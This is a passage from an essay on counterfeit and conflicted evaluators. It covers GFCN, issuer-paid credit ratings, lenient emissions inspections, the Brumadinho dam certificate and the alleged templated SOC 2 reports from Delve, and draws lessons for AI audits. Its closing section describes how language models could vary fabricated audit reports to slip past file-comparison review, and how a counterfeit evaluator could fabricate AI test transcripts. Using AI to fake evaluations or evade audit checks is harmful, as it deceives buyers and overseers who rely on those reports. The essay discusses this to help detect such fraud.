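GFCN's membership figures count individual experts, whereas the IFCN's count organizations that have passed an assessment. Казаков (2026), in *Посольство РФ осудило блокировку Google-аккаунта ассоциации по фактчекингу*, a report for the Russian state news site Vesti, says GFCN has more than 130 experts from 55 countries. That is almost as many countries as the IFCN's 57, but some of the experts may do very little. McManagan, in *The 'fact check' network waging a war on truth*, found 26 listed soon after the launch, including the Australian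 academic Tim Anderson, whose byline appeared on none of the site's articles. Rosauro, writing for the Brazilian fact-checker Lupa, later found that the members included businesspeople in Africa and Venezuelan politicians.

### What happens when someone checks the checks

GFCN's articles look like fact-checks and cite statistics as real ones do. One about Romania's elections cited a 2024 Eurobarometer survey as evidence that only 13% of Romanians favored Ukraine's status as a candidate for EU membership. When journalists at the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle looked up the survey, they found much higher support (DW, *Fact check*, 2025). Citing a public source makes an article look rigorous, but it also lets anyone check the claim. When AI evaluators keep their test questions private, often for good reasons, outsiders can't check their results this way, so a counterfeit evaluator could copy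 their reports with less risk of being caught.

Much of the site's content wasn't fact-checking. Nilsson-Julien reports in *Russia launches fact-checking website which conceals pro-Kremlin narratives* that Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, reviewed 39 articles from June 2025 and found that at least 15 mainly promoted the network and its members. An earlier article called the seizure of homes in occupied Mariupol legal and ended with a note that it reflected the author's personal position, although under GFCN's code, fact-checkers are supposed to keep personal opinions out of their published work. In another article, a contributor disputed a Norwegian report that ChatGPT advances Russian interests. Rosauro found that the argument rested largely on praise for TASS, GFCN's co-founder, and left out the investigation behind the Norwegian report.

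Most of these critics have a stake in the matter. McManagan's news agency belongs to the IFCN, and other critics work for fact-checkers that GFCN was attacking. But the most damaging evidence, GFCN's own code and a public survey, is easy to verify without trusting them.

GFCN had a forerunner in War on Fakes, a Telegram channel that appeared at the start of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Journalists have connected it to Dialog Regions, the branch of ANO Dialog that TASS names as GFCN's co-founder. *Fact-Checkers on the Fringe* (Montaña-Niño, Vziatysheva et al., 2024) compared War on Fakes with eight other unaccredited fact-checkers from Russia, Brazil, India, China and Singapore, and deducted one point for each failing in how an organization operated, such as hiding its owners or funding. War on Fakes scored lowest, at minus six. It named neither its owners nor its funders,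 and it "debunked" reports about the war by citing official Russian statements.

The Indian government's PIB Fact Check had the highest transparency score, minus one. It is open about who owns and funds it, which is most of what the score measures. But it gave sources in only about a fifth of its posts, and some of its attacks on opposition politicians had no source or a confidential one. A transparency score can't replace a judgment about independence, and this would also be true for AI evaluators.

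None of the nine published a verdict that a claim was true. They mostly used the labels "fake" and "rumor", whereas an established fact-checker such as PolitiFact has six ratings, from "true" to "pants on fire". The equivalent warning sign in an AI evaluator would be that it has never failed a developer. Sham organizations can remove these signs fairly easily, by confirming a few harmless claims or failing a few small developers.

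Sham fact-checkers find it much harder to publish verdicts that hurt their patrons. The Chinese site Youju seems to have tried to check facts properly. It followed the IFCN's standards and worked with volunteers and journalism schools, but censors still limited the topics it could cover. Holan told DW that fact-checkers "must be free to publish findings that contradict the government", and doubted that GFCN's members were free to do so.

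### A British party calls itself a fact-checker

On November 19, 2019, Boris Johnson and his Labour opponent, Jeremy Corbyn, met in a televised debate before Britain's general election. During the debate, the Conservative Party's press office renamed its Twitter account "factcheckUK", gave it a new logo, and posted rebuttals of Corbyn in the style of a fact-checking service. It changed the name back afterward.

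The account's handle, CCHQPress, stayed visible in smaller type, and the party's chairman, James Cleverly, argued that this made its ownership clear. But the account also kept its blue tick, which at the time meant that Twitter had checked who ran it, and the party displayed that tick next to a different name. Twitter said the party had misled the public and threatened action if it did so again, but imposed no penalty.

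This deception was far smaller than GFCN's. It lasted one evening, and Britain's real fact-checkers could object immediately and publicly, which independent journalists in Russia can't safely do. But the incentive was similar, because undecided voters give little weight to a party press officer's rebuttal and might give more to the same rebuttal from a fact-checker. A free press and competitive elections didn't remove that temptation. A developer's marketing department could similarly give its own test results the name and layout of an outside evaluation.

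### Did the imitation work?

There is little evidence that GFCN has gained many readers or any official standing outside Russia. Its supporters announce how many experts and countries have joined, but those numbers don't measure readership. War on Fakes did find an audience, with 622,187 Telegram followers in September 2023. That count doesn't show whether anyone mistook it for an independent fact-checker, because people who already supported the war may have followed it for the war news.

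An organization that is refused accreditation doesn't necessarily lose its audience either. The IFCN rejected OpIndia, a site that defends India's governing party, because the site lacked a commitment to nonpartisanship and fairness. In 2023, Montaña-Niño and colleagues counted 419,000 subscribers to its YouTube channel. Rejection kept OpIndia out of programs that required IFCN status, but people could still read the site.

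In October 2026, GFCN asked the UN's human rights monitors in Ukraine to check the names on a memorial in Bucha, where Russian troops killed civilians in 2022. GFCN claimed that at least 198 of the people listed did not fit the description of civilians who had died in the town. Anyone can write to the UN, so the request does not show that the UN accepted GFCN. But it did produce a useful headline in Russia, *Международные фактчекеры призвали ООН проверить данные мемориала в Буче* (Казаков, 2026), which attributed the appeal simply to "international fact-checkers".

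Google closed GFCN's account on November 19, 2026, and GFCN says it lost its YouTube channel as a result. GFCN says Google cited export restrictions and sanctions, so the closure probably had nothing to do with the quality of its fact-checks. GFCN disputes those grounds and says it isn't under sanctions. Life.ru's *Захарова назвала блокировку GFCN попыткой подавить конкуренцию* (2026) reports Zakharova's explanation that such decisions are made when existing international organizations face competitors.

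The network may be more useful in Russia, where it doesn't need outside recognition. In September 2026, TASS interviewed a Romanian blogger who accused European media of spreading crude fakes about Russia. Карымова (2026), in *В GFCN заявили, что европейские СМИ пестрят противоречивыми фейками о России*, reported the interview for Vesti's readers and introduced the blogger as a GFCN expert, a title given to her by the network TASS had helped found.

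## How did ratings agencies and inspectors come to serve the firms they judged?

Unlike GFCN, credit rating agencies, vehicle inspectors and dam engineers have real expertise and were not founded to imitate other organizations. When their judgments came to serve the companies they judged, the cause was usually an ordinary commercial arrangement in which the company chose and paid its evaluator and could switch to another.

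An example with invented numbers shows how this can work on an honest firm. An inspection firm expects $1 million in future fees from a client and finds a fault at the client's plant. If it reports the fault, there is a 30% chance that the client will leave, for an expected loss of $300,000. If it lets the fault pass, there is a 1% chance of a public disaster that would destroy its reputation, which is worth $20 million in future business, for an expected loss of $200,000. The firm therefore expects to lose less money by letting the fault pass. That would change if its reputation were worth $50 million, because the expected loss from staying silent would rise to $500,000. Neither calculation includes the harm that a disaster would do to other people.

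Managers notice which inspectors keep their clients, and borderline faults start to look acceptable, probably without anyone at the firm ever doing this calculation. Rival firms add to the pressure by making it easier for the client to leave.

### How bond issuers came to pay for their own ratings

A credit rating is a grade, from AAA down to D, for how likely a borrower is to repay. John Moody published the first ones for corporate securities in 1909, in a book that graded most listed railroad bonds. Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2023), in *The Value of Ratings*, find that public information largely explained his grades and that no regulation depended on them. Even so, when Moody graded a bond lower than its price implied, investors demanded a higher yield.

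For decades investors paid for ratings by subscription. Moody's began charging issuers, the companies and governments that sell bonds, in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. The reason may have been innocent. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) cites an observation that the change coincided with the spread of cheap photocopying, which let subscribers share ratings with people who hadn't paid. AI audits have the same problem, since it is hard to charge readers for a safety report that everyone can read.

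By 2008, S&P charged corporate issuers up to 0.0425% of the amount borrowed for most bonds, or $212,500 on a $500 million bond. A good grade was worth much more than that to an issuer. Banks and insurers had to hold more capital against bonds with low grades, and many pension funds could buy only "investment grade" bonds, meaning BBB or better. An issuer graded just below that lost many potential buyers.

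### What happened when S&P changed who paid

From 1970 until mid-1974, issuers paid Moody's while investors still paid S&P. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) used this difference to isolate the effect of who paid. They took corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978 and compared the two agencies' grades for the same bond.

Before S&P's switch, Moody's gave higher grades than S&P. Afterwards, S&P's grades rose until they matched Moody's. A recession or a change in the quality of bonds should have affected both agencies, so it can't easily explain why S&P's grades rose relative to Moody's after the switch.

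S&P raised its grades by an average of about a fifth of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up a full category. The increase lowered the interest rate on a typical bond by about 0.1 percentage points, saving the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P raised grades only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better grade.

This is strong evidence that payment made S&P more lenient, but the more lenient grades weren't necessarily wrong, since S&P might have been too strict when investors were paying. If it had only been correcting that strictness, however, the other bonds' grades should have risen too.

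Investors may also prefer inflated ratings when regulation depends on them. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) finds that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tends to upgrade bonds with higher yields. An insurer that wants the extra yield also wants the higher rating, because it can then hold less capital against the bond.

### What happened when a third agency grew

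US legislators and regulators had long hoped that competition would improve ratings. The expansion of Fitch, then a much smaller agency than Moody's or S&P, tested this idea. Fitch merged with one rival in 1997 and bought two more in 2000. In the median industry, its share of corporate bond ratings rose from under a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Its share grew more in some industries than in others. Between the late 1990s and the early 2000s, its average share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate, but only from 12% to 15% in air, water and truck transport.

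Becker and Milbourn used this unevenness to see how Moody's and S&P behaved where competition grew most. Both gave higher grades there, and the grades tracked bond yields less closely. S&P's grades also became worse at predicting default. In one version of the analysis, companies rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as investment-grade companies when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

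The two economists tested several other explanations. Fitch's share did not follow growth in debt or profits, so the result doesn't seem to come from Fitch expanding in booming industries, where companies deserved better grades. Accounting ratios predicted defaults as well where Fitch had grown as elsewhere, so it doesn't seem to have grown where defaults were harder to predict. Auditor shopping doesn't explain the result either, because Moody's and S&P rate nearly every public corporate bond in the United States, and a company that dislikes its grade can't prevent publication by refusing to pay.

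Becker and Milbourn prefer the remaining explanation, that competition made a reputation for accuracy less valuable. An agency earns business in later years by grading accurately today, and once Fitch was taking a share of that business, Moody's and S&P had less reason to invest in accuracy. This explanation is an inference, since the data cover grades and defaults but not motives.

### How mortgage securities got their AAA grades

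Banks that sold mortgage securities, unlike ordinary bond issuers, could get rid of an unwelcome rating. The most notorious of these securities were collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO is a pool of loans or bonds that a bank divides into slices, called tranches. The top tranche has the first claim on the money coming in, so it can deserve an AAA grade even if much of the pool is risky. Investors pay more for AAA debt, so the bank wants the AAA tranche to be as large as possible.

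*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) describes how a bank got a collateralized debt obligation (CDO) rated. The bank could first run the agency's software for free to see what grades a design would probably earn. It then sent an outline of the deal to the agency's business manager, who passed it to the analysts, and the two sides discussed the assumptions. If they couldn't agree, the bank could pay a small fee to break the contract and go to another agency. The first agency could hardly publish a rating after that, because the bank controlled the information it needed. The sale documents typically required particular grades from particular agencies, so a bank that failed to get them had to redesign the deal.

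Griffin and Tang studied 916 CDOs from 1997 to 2007, using data from one of the three big agencies. They compared the AAA tranche that the agency's own model supported with the one that the agency approved. To check that the agency's model was reasonable, they built a simple model, and the two models' results had a correlation of 0.82. The correlation between the agency's model and its ratings was only 0.49, so a large part of each rating came from something other than the model.

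The adjustments mostly favored the banks. 84% of them made the AAA tranche larger, and the average adjustment added 12.1 percentage points to the tranche's share of the deal. The weakest deals received the largest increases. In the fifth of CDOs with the smallest AAA tranches under the model, the model supported an average of 42.6% of the deal, and the agency added another 26.8 points. In the strongest fifth, the model supported about 85%, and the agency added essentially nothing.

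Adjusting a model's result can be justified, because analysts may know things that the model leaves out. But the obvious justifications, such as insurance on the deal or an experienced manager, did not explain these adjustments, and CDOs with larger ones later had worse downgrades. The agency also failed to meet its own published standard. Until April 2007, more than nine in ten of its AAA tranches met only the default limit for AA. Griffin and Tang estimate that if the agency had followed both its model and its standards, it would have rated the AAA tranches BBB on average.

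They could not show why the agency did this. S&P's president told Congress in October 2008 that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, had found no evidence that S&P compromised its standards to please issuers. The SEC had examined more than two million emails, only a few of which were embarrassing.

Comparing the agencies with each other gives better evidence about their motives. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* finds that agencies adjusted their CDO ratings upward when a competitor was using more lenient assumptions, as one would expect if they feared losing the client. A second rating adds little assurance when both agencies are trying to keep the same client. Investors paid extra for CDOs rated by both Moody's and S&P, yet AAA tranches with both ratings defaulted more often than those with only one.

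According to *Credit Rating Crisis* (2010), CDOs built from mortgages and other consumer debt accounted for 42% of all write-downs at financial institutions worldwide. Citigroup alone had written off $34.1 billion on them by October 2008.

### Didn't the agencies have reputations to protect?

Rating agencies' standard reply to worries about their conflict of interest was that no single fee was worth a false grade. Investors would ignore an agency whose AAA bonds defaulted, they argued, and issuers wouldn't pay for grades that investors ignored. In June 2007, shortly before CDOs suffered large losses, a Wall Street analyst reported S&P's view that "reputation is more important than revenues".

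Some historical evidence supports this argument. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a US Senate report, quotes an academic as saying that after the crash of 1929, investors lost interest in buying ratings from agencies that had failed to foresee the fall in bond values, and the business stagnated for decades. Becker and Milbourn also cite Covitz and Harrison's study of Moody's and S&P from 1997 to 2002, which found that concern for reputation outweighed conflicts of interest. Competition doesn't always do harm. Another study found that ratings became more informative when S&P began rating insurance companies alongside the established agency A.M. Best.

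Reputation failed to keep CDO ratings accurate, probably in part because a bad rating can go unnoticed for a long time. Many corporate bonds, for example, take ten or 20 years to mature. Stock analysts make short-term forecasts, and their pay comes indirectly from investors rather than from the companies they analyze. Becker and Milbourn note that competition seems to improve analysts' work.

The boom gave ratings agencies more reason to be lenient. Moody's revenue rose from $457 million in 1997 to $2,259 million in 2007, and the industry's growth was concentrated in securities like CDOs. If a boom is temporary, leniency now earns much more than a good reputation could earn later.

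The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) argues that issuer-paid ratings give a stronger and less biased signal than investor-paid or government-sponsored ratings. It points out that even among mortgage securities and collateralized debt obligations in the financial crisis, those with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years.

This is compatible with what Griffin and Tang found. Ratings can rank bonds correctly even if they are all too high, but a pension fund that may buy only investment-grade bonds also needs the level to be right. A pass-or-fail AI audit doesn't produce a ranking, so only the level matters.

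AI auditing looks more like the CDO market than stock analysis. It has a few large clients who control the evidence, and the disasters it is meant to prevent are rare. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms that stop developers from shopping for favorable auditors, and call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

### Garages that compete on leniency

Vehicle inspection is a good place to study competition because inspectors perform millions of similar tests and the government often fixes the price. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 28 million emissions tests from 2007 to 2010 at 11,423 private facilities in New York State. A test cost about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Most facilities also did repairs, which could bring in thousands of dollars a year from a single car. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely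 to return to the same facility the next year.

Each additional inspection facility within 0.2 miles raised a car's chance of passing by a little under 0.1 percentage points. Because only 7% of cars failed, this meant that one more nearby rival let through roughly one in every hundred cars that should have failed.

Evidence from two groups suggests that garages with more competitors nearby pass more cars to keep customers, rather than because local cars are cleaner or mechanics learn tricks from their neighbors. Some facilities test only their own organization's vehicles, such as police cars, and have no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise with the number of facilities nearby. Competition also had no clear effect on results for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages.

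The effect was also concentrated in cars built before 2001, which are easier to pass dishonestly. The test reads the car's onboard computer, and a mechanic can erase the stored faults just beforehand. Erasing them also resets several self-checks, which the car completes only after a lot of driving. The rules allowed older cars to take the test with two self-checks incomplete, and newer cars with only one.

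New facilities responded at least three times as strongly to nearby rivals as established facilities did. Four in ten new facilities closed within a year. Because the price was fixed, they couldn't attract customers with a discount, and leniency was one of the few things they could offer. New AI evaluators without a reputation might face a similar temptation, although they could also compete on price.

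Stricter rules don't necessarily help if the same inspectors apply them. Pierce and Snyder's *Discretion and manipulation by experts* found that immediately after a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed.

The small effect in New York may understate the problem. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) studied Chile, where the government decides how many inspection companies each local market has. About half of the markets had only one. The paper used more than 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old to examine what happened when a competitor entered.

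Pass rates at the existing companies rose by nearly 10 percentage points. Smog test pass rates rose from 90% to about 95%, so these companies rejected about half as many cars for pollution. Air pollution in those places increased by about 20%. The effect was strongest where one company had previously held a monopoly, and further competitors had little additional effect. When the researchers applied Bennett and colleagues' method to Santiago, which already had several competitors, they found virtually no effect, although other evidence pointed to misconduct there. New York's garages may also have been lenient before the next rival opened.

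Chilean pass rates began rising at least two quarters before the new competitor arrived. Barahona and colleagues suggest that the existing companies were building a reputation for easy passes. If so, concern for their reputation made them more lenient, because their customers were drivers who wanted a certificate, and the people who breathed the exhaust had no say in who did the inspection.

### The certificate for the Brumadinho dam

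On January 25, 2019, a dam holding mining waste collapsed at Brumadinho, in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais, and killed 270 people, according to the SEC (2022). The dam belonged to Vale, one of the world's largest iron ore producers. TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company, had certified the dam as stable in June and September 2018.

People inside TÜV SÜD had doubts before the first certificate. Fox News (2019) quotes internal emails about liquefaction, in which waterlogged waste suddenly loses strength and flows like a liquid. In May 2018, someone wrote of the study then under way that "everything points that it won't pass", and a November email said the dam "has a liquefaction problem".

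The evidence that Vale replaced a firm reluctant to approve the dam with one that was willing comes mostly from allegations by Brazilian prosecutors (Insurance Journal, 2019). They described this as one of several such moves by Vale's geotechnical unit, which the company had created to improve safety after another deadly dam collapse in 2015. Fox News reports that Vale fired two firms that had refused to certify the dam before it hired TÜV SÜD, while *When commodity traders get caught*, by the Swiss NGO Public Eye, mentions one.

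Prosecutors also allege that Vale executives pressured a TÜV SÜD engineer to sign the declaration or risk losing the contract, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Brazil prosecutor arrests employees of Vale*. If so, Vale used its power to drop an auditor as well as to choose one.

TÜV SÜD replies that the declaration it sent to Vale described the dam's condition at the time and came with a very comprehensive report. That report may well have contained warnings, but they would have been little use to the people living and working below the dam if everyone else acted on the declaration.

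An investigating committee at Vale similarly found that the company had put obtaining declarations first, "regardless of the actual safety situation of the dam", according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *O rompimento da barragem de Brumadinho foi causada por uma normalização*. The committee concluded that Vale's most senior managers had not known how fragile the dam was.

TÜV SÜD had a valuable international reputation, and certifying one Brazilian dam could hardly have been worth risking it. That risk may not have prevented the certification because the benefit and the harm fell on different people. An engineer or a local office would feel the loss of a contract at once, whereas a scandal would hurt the whole company, and only if the dam broke.

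The legal consequences have been slow. In April 2022 the SEC charged Vale with misleading investors, alleging that it had manipulated safety audits and obtained fraudulent stability certificates since 2016. The Securities Enforcement Empirical Database records that the case was resolved in March 2023 for $55.9 million in penalties and repaid gains. In Germany, five relatives of victims and two NGOs filed a complaint against TÜV SÜD in October 2019, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany (re role in Brumadinho dam collapse)*. More than seven years later, the engineers who certified the dam have yet to give evidence there, but they are due to do so in Munich, according to Nascimento's *Engenheiros que atestaram estabilidade de barragem da Vale em Brumadinho serão ouvidos* (December 1, 2026).

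Other auditors changed their behavior much faster. Later in 2019, external auditors refused to renew the stability certificates of 13 Vale dams and four dikes, according to Safe To Work's *Vale fails safety certification for 17 dams and dikes*. Vale said the auditors had reinterpreted the available data and made more conservative assumptions about the strength of the material. Some of this was probably honest learning from a disaster, but the auditors could have made cautious assumptions before it too.

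## How are counterfeit audits produced, and how were they exposed?

TÜV SÜD studied the Brumadinho dam before certifying it, a step that counterfeit auditors skip. The largest recent case is still an allegation. In March 2026, a group of anonymous customers accused Delve, a US startup valued at $300 million, of supplying hundreds of companies with security audits in which the auditors had tested nothing. Delve denies it.

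### What a SOC 2 report is, and who may sign one

A hospital that stores patient records with a software company can't inspect that company's computers, so it asks for a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report. In the report, an outside accountant gives an opinion on the company's safeguards, or controls, for customer data. One control might be that the company deletes a customer's data when the customer leaves. A Type II report, the more demanding kind, covers whether the controls worked over a period of months.

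In a SOC 2 audit, the company describes its own systems and lists its controls. The auditor then decides how to test each control, records the results and writes the opinion. Companies choose which of five areas to include, such as security or privacy, so two SOC 2 reports may cover different things.

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the standards for these reports and has an offering for AI agents with the company AIUC. State law allows only licensed certified public accountants (CPAs) to sign the reports, AICPA vice president Amy Pawlicki explains in *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* (2026), an interview in the institute's magazine, Journal of Accountancy. She also says a SOC 2 report gives the same level of assurance as an audit of a company's financial statements.

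State boards of accountancy license the signers. The AICPA can discipline its members, and it runs a peer review program in which one accounting firm examines a sample of another's work, normally every three years. Maner Costerisan's *AICPA Peer Review Updates* describes an AICPA system where state boards can look up the firms they regulate.

On paper, this is far more supervision than any AI evaluator has, but it has gaps. Pearlman points out in *The Gap in AICPA Peer Review for New CPA Firms* that a new firm's first peer review is ordinarily due 18 months after it enrolls. Until then, the firm can truthfully advertise that it has enrolled, even though nobody has reviewed its work. If its owners then move to another new firm, they may get another 18 months without review.

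If a signer isn't a member, the AICPA can only refer them to a state board or other authority. The SEC gets involved when public companies are affected, but most buyers of SOC 2 reports are private companies. In *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, the accountant Oliver asks whether anyone monitors how many reports a firm signs and how alike they are.

### How Delve allegedly produced the reports

Delve sells software that helps companies prepare for audits, and it advertised AI agents that would do most of the work in days. The detailed allegations come from *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), a pseudonymous post by people from several client companies who had compared notes.

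Delve first offered the lead writer's company a SOC 2 report for $15,000. After the company mentioned a competitor, Delve cut the price to $6,000 and added a second certification and a 200-hour penetration test, in which experts try to break into the client's systems. Even if the full $6,000 had gone to the testers, they would have earned only $30 an hour. The writer says the test never took place and that Delve told the company an automated scan would be enough.

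When the company first logged in, Delve's software offered it a public "trust page" that already listed its security measures as complete. Most of the remaining work was accepting documents that Delve had already filled in, including ten standard risks and the minutes of a board meeting that never happened. The process took about four hours, plus two for each employee. Doing the work properly later took the company more than 200 hours.

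According to DeepDelver, Delve kept a spreadsheet with a row for each client, and a script copied the client's name, website and cloud provider from that row into a template. The template already contained the auditor's tests, the results and the final opinion. The client added a signature, a few paragraphs about itself and two diagrams, and an audit firm signed the report.

The spreadsheet contains some good evidence of how the counterfeit audits were produced. Some rows have random letters such as "sdf" where a company's name should be, and the same letters appear in the matching reports. One draft has the cover of one audit firm and the license number of another. Earlier reports leave out the word "The" at the start of a sentence about organization charts, but every report since early August 2025 includes it.

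DeepDelver also describes a deception that can work on an honest auditor. A firm with a better reputation audited Delve's client Lovable and seems to have written its own tests. The firm's report still repeated Delve's standard description of security measures, and the evidence included the same board minutes other clients had received. DeepDelver assumes the auditor was misled.

### How strong is the evidence?

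The most quoted finding, that 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports were nearly identical, rests on a text search. DeepDelver took an awkward sentence from the section in which each company is meant to describe its own security, and found it in 493 of the reports. A shared sentence doesn't prove that whole reports were nearly identical, because auditors deliberately use a lot of standard wording. Searches for other odd sentences gave almost the same count, which supports the finding, but the figure alone doesn't show that nobody did any testing.

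The 259 Type II reports are stronger evidence because the repeated text includes test results. All 259 state, with the same word missing, that the auditor could not test how the company handled security incidents because none had been reported. There may have been no incidents, since many clients were small startups and the audit period was typically three months. But all 259 also record that no customer had left and that no key employee's role had changed significantly.

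If each company had a 99% chance of keeping all its customers during the audit period, the chance that all 259 did so would be about 7%. With a 90% chance each, it would be about one in 700 billion.

The leaked files were drafts, however, and Delve reportedly told one client that a draft was only a starting point. A conscientious auditor could have deleted the ready-made results and done real tests. DeepDelver compared drafts with the final reports for two clients, Ziina and Cluely, and found that only a digital signature had changed. Two published comparisons aren't enough to establish what happened to hundreds of reports, but anyone who has a final report and its leaked draft can check them the same way.

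The claim that auditors signed without testing is harder to confirm, because no outsider watched them work. DeepDelver infers it from results that describe tests that could not have taken place. For example, the lead writer's company had no contractors, yet its report said the auditor had sampled new contractors and checked their confidentiality agreements. This evidence is damning if true, but it depends on an anonymous customer's account.

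In an email that DeepDelver reproduces, Delve's chief executive confirmed to clients that a document with links to draft audit reports had been exposed. He blamed human error and called the claims about those reports false.

According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), Delve responds that it doesn't issue compliance reports and that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions. It also says that the supposedly pre-filled evidence consisted of standard templates and that customers can choose their own auditors. In a video on April 3, the founders blamed "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower", according to MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2026).

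The first part of this defense doesn't contradict the allegation, which is that Delve wrote the reports and auditors signed them. Standard templates could explain why hundreds of companies had the same password policy, but they don't easily explain why the drafts contained test results before the clients had supplied their information. The files could also be authentic even if someone obtained them improperly.

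### What has happened since

Y Combinator, a startup program that had backed Delve, removed the company in early April. Several clients, including Lovable and Wispr Flow, said they were moving to other platforms, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. A class action naming Delve reached federal court in Northern California on April 21, according to *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, a blog post by WeMoral, which sells whistleblowing software.

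The AICPA says it is looking into the allegations. In a notice on its *System and Organization Controls* page, it promises to act against members who broke professional standards, skipped peer review or lacked a license. The notice does not name Delve or announce any findings. No court or state board appears to have publicly ruled on the allegations.

The AICPA has moved faster on its general rules. In May 2026, it warned peer reviewers that examining a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. Where the risk looks high, reviewers should compare several files, often about five, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. The AICPA also planned to start contacting the leaders of upcoming reviews on June 1. It has since proposed changes to the criteria for SOC 2 reports and is taking comments until mid-January, the Journal of Accountancy reports.

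Comparing five files is a sensible remedy because a copied report can look normal on its own. In Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (2026), published the month before DeepDelver's post, Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman complained that any five reports from some high-volume providers were identical except for the logo. Schellman competes with these cheap providers, but a reviewer could have checked his claim in an afternoon.

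### Why nobody had much reason to look

Most of Delve's clients wanted a SOC 2 report because their own customers demanded one. A thorough audit might have found problems that delayed a sale. Over time, clients also had more reason not to look closely, because a client that found its report was false would also learn that it had misled its customers. The lead writer of DeepDelver's post admits that their company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate. When Delve's software later gave false answers to a customer's security questions, the company sent them and "kept our mouths shut".

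The buyer's employee who approves a supplier usually needs a report for the file, and can point to it if the supplier later has a breach. Chio (2026), in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*, argues that buyers have been asking whether a supplier has a report when they should ask whether the supplier does what the report claims. Chio runs a company that sells supplier checks, so he benefits if buyers agree, but DeepDelver's experience supports him, since quite a few large customers never opened the report.

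Other customers did ask for the penetration test results, which didn't exist, and several deals collapsed. But a buyer who spots a doubtful report can choose another supplier and has little to gain by warning others. SOC 2 reports also go only to a restricted set of readers, so most buyers had no second report to compare with theirs.

The auditors had the strongest reason not to look for problems. DeepDelver says that over 99% of Delve's clients had recently gone through one of two audit firms, although Delve disputes that it limited their choice. If a platform sends an auditor 400 clients at $1,000 each, failing one client could put all $400,000 at risk, whereas a ratings agency that offended one bond issuer might lose only that issuer's business.

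Low fees also make real testing impractical. When the writer approached the audit firms directly, one of their directors offered both a SOC 2 report and the second certification for under $2,000. At $100 an hour, that would cover less than 20 hours of work for both audits.

Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (2026) warns accountants about contracts that would make this worse. In some, the platform sells the audit as part of a package and sets the auditor's fee. Others impose a fixed deadline, forbid the auditor from disparaging the platform, or make the auditor pay the platform for access to evidence. AI evaluators could face similar terms if they came to depend on a testing platform or broker to bring them clients.

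### A university with no sign of students

Buyers who can't judge an auditor may check who accredits it, but accreditors can approve institutions that barely exist. In February 2020, USA Today reported that its journalists had found no sign of students or staff at Reagan National University in Sioux Falls, South Dakota.

The university nevertheless had accreditation from the Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools (ACICS), which the US Department of Education recognized as a reliable judge of colleges. A prospective student who checked would have found both the accreditation and the federal recognition in order.

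Unlike GFCN, which was founded as an imitation, ACICS had accredited real colleges for decades and relied on their fees. Still, its approval of Reagan National was no more informative to students than a counterfeit accreditor's would have been.

The department already had plenty of warning about ACICS. It withdrew recognition in 2016 after large for-profit college chains accredited by ACICS collapsed, but restored it in 2018. It later withdrew recognition again, and ACICS lost its final appeal in 2022.

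Reporters exposed Reagan National by going to look for it. The Delve allegations began with a careless sharing setting and an anonymous email to clients in December 2025. A few customers then searched the leaked reports for repeated sentences. Neither check required much expertise, and the people who made them were outside the chain of fees and approvals. They also had something to inspect, which outsiders to an AI audit usually lack.

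### What automated writing changes

AI would help counterfeiters more by making every copy different than by making reports cheaper to write, since copying a template already costs almost nothing. DeepDelver complains that Delve used hardly any AI, despite its advertising.

A language model could describe each client's systems in fresh words, invent a minor security incident for one company and a departing customer for another, and add an occasional small failure so that the results looked honest. A 30,000-word report is roughly 40,000 tokens, the word fragments by which AI companies usually charge, so it would cost about a dollar to write at an illustrative price of $25 per million tokens. These reports would not contain the repeated sentences and the missing word that gave the leaked reports away, and the AICPA's comparison of five files would probably reveal nothing.

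Reviewers could instead ask whether the auditor had time to do the work. If five auditors each work 1,800 hours a year and together issue 500 reports, they can spend an average of at most 18 hours on each. The AICPA already tells peer reviewers to consider whether timelines are reasonable. But honest auditors use AI too, and as they get faster, a quick report becomes weaker evidence that the work wasn't done.

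AI also makes checking easier. A buyer could have a model read every supplier's report, flag a control whose recorded test makes no sense, and draft requests for the underlying evidence. This would help most against counterfeits made with little effort. A determined counterfeiter could generate that evidence too, including computer logs and meeting minutes, so a buyer would eventually have to check something the counterfeiter doesn't control.

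The same trick might work in AI safety auditing, although this is an inference from SOC 2 and the Delve case doesn't show it. A counterfeit evaluator could use one model to fabricate transcripts of tests on another. An outsider who repeated a test and got a different answer couldn't be sure that the transcript was fake, since models' answers vary. The developer might be able to tell from its usage logs that the evaluator had never run the model, but it would have little reason to publish the logs if the report was favorable.

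## What happens to honest evaluators when dishonest ones join them?

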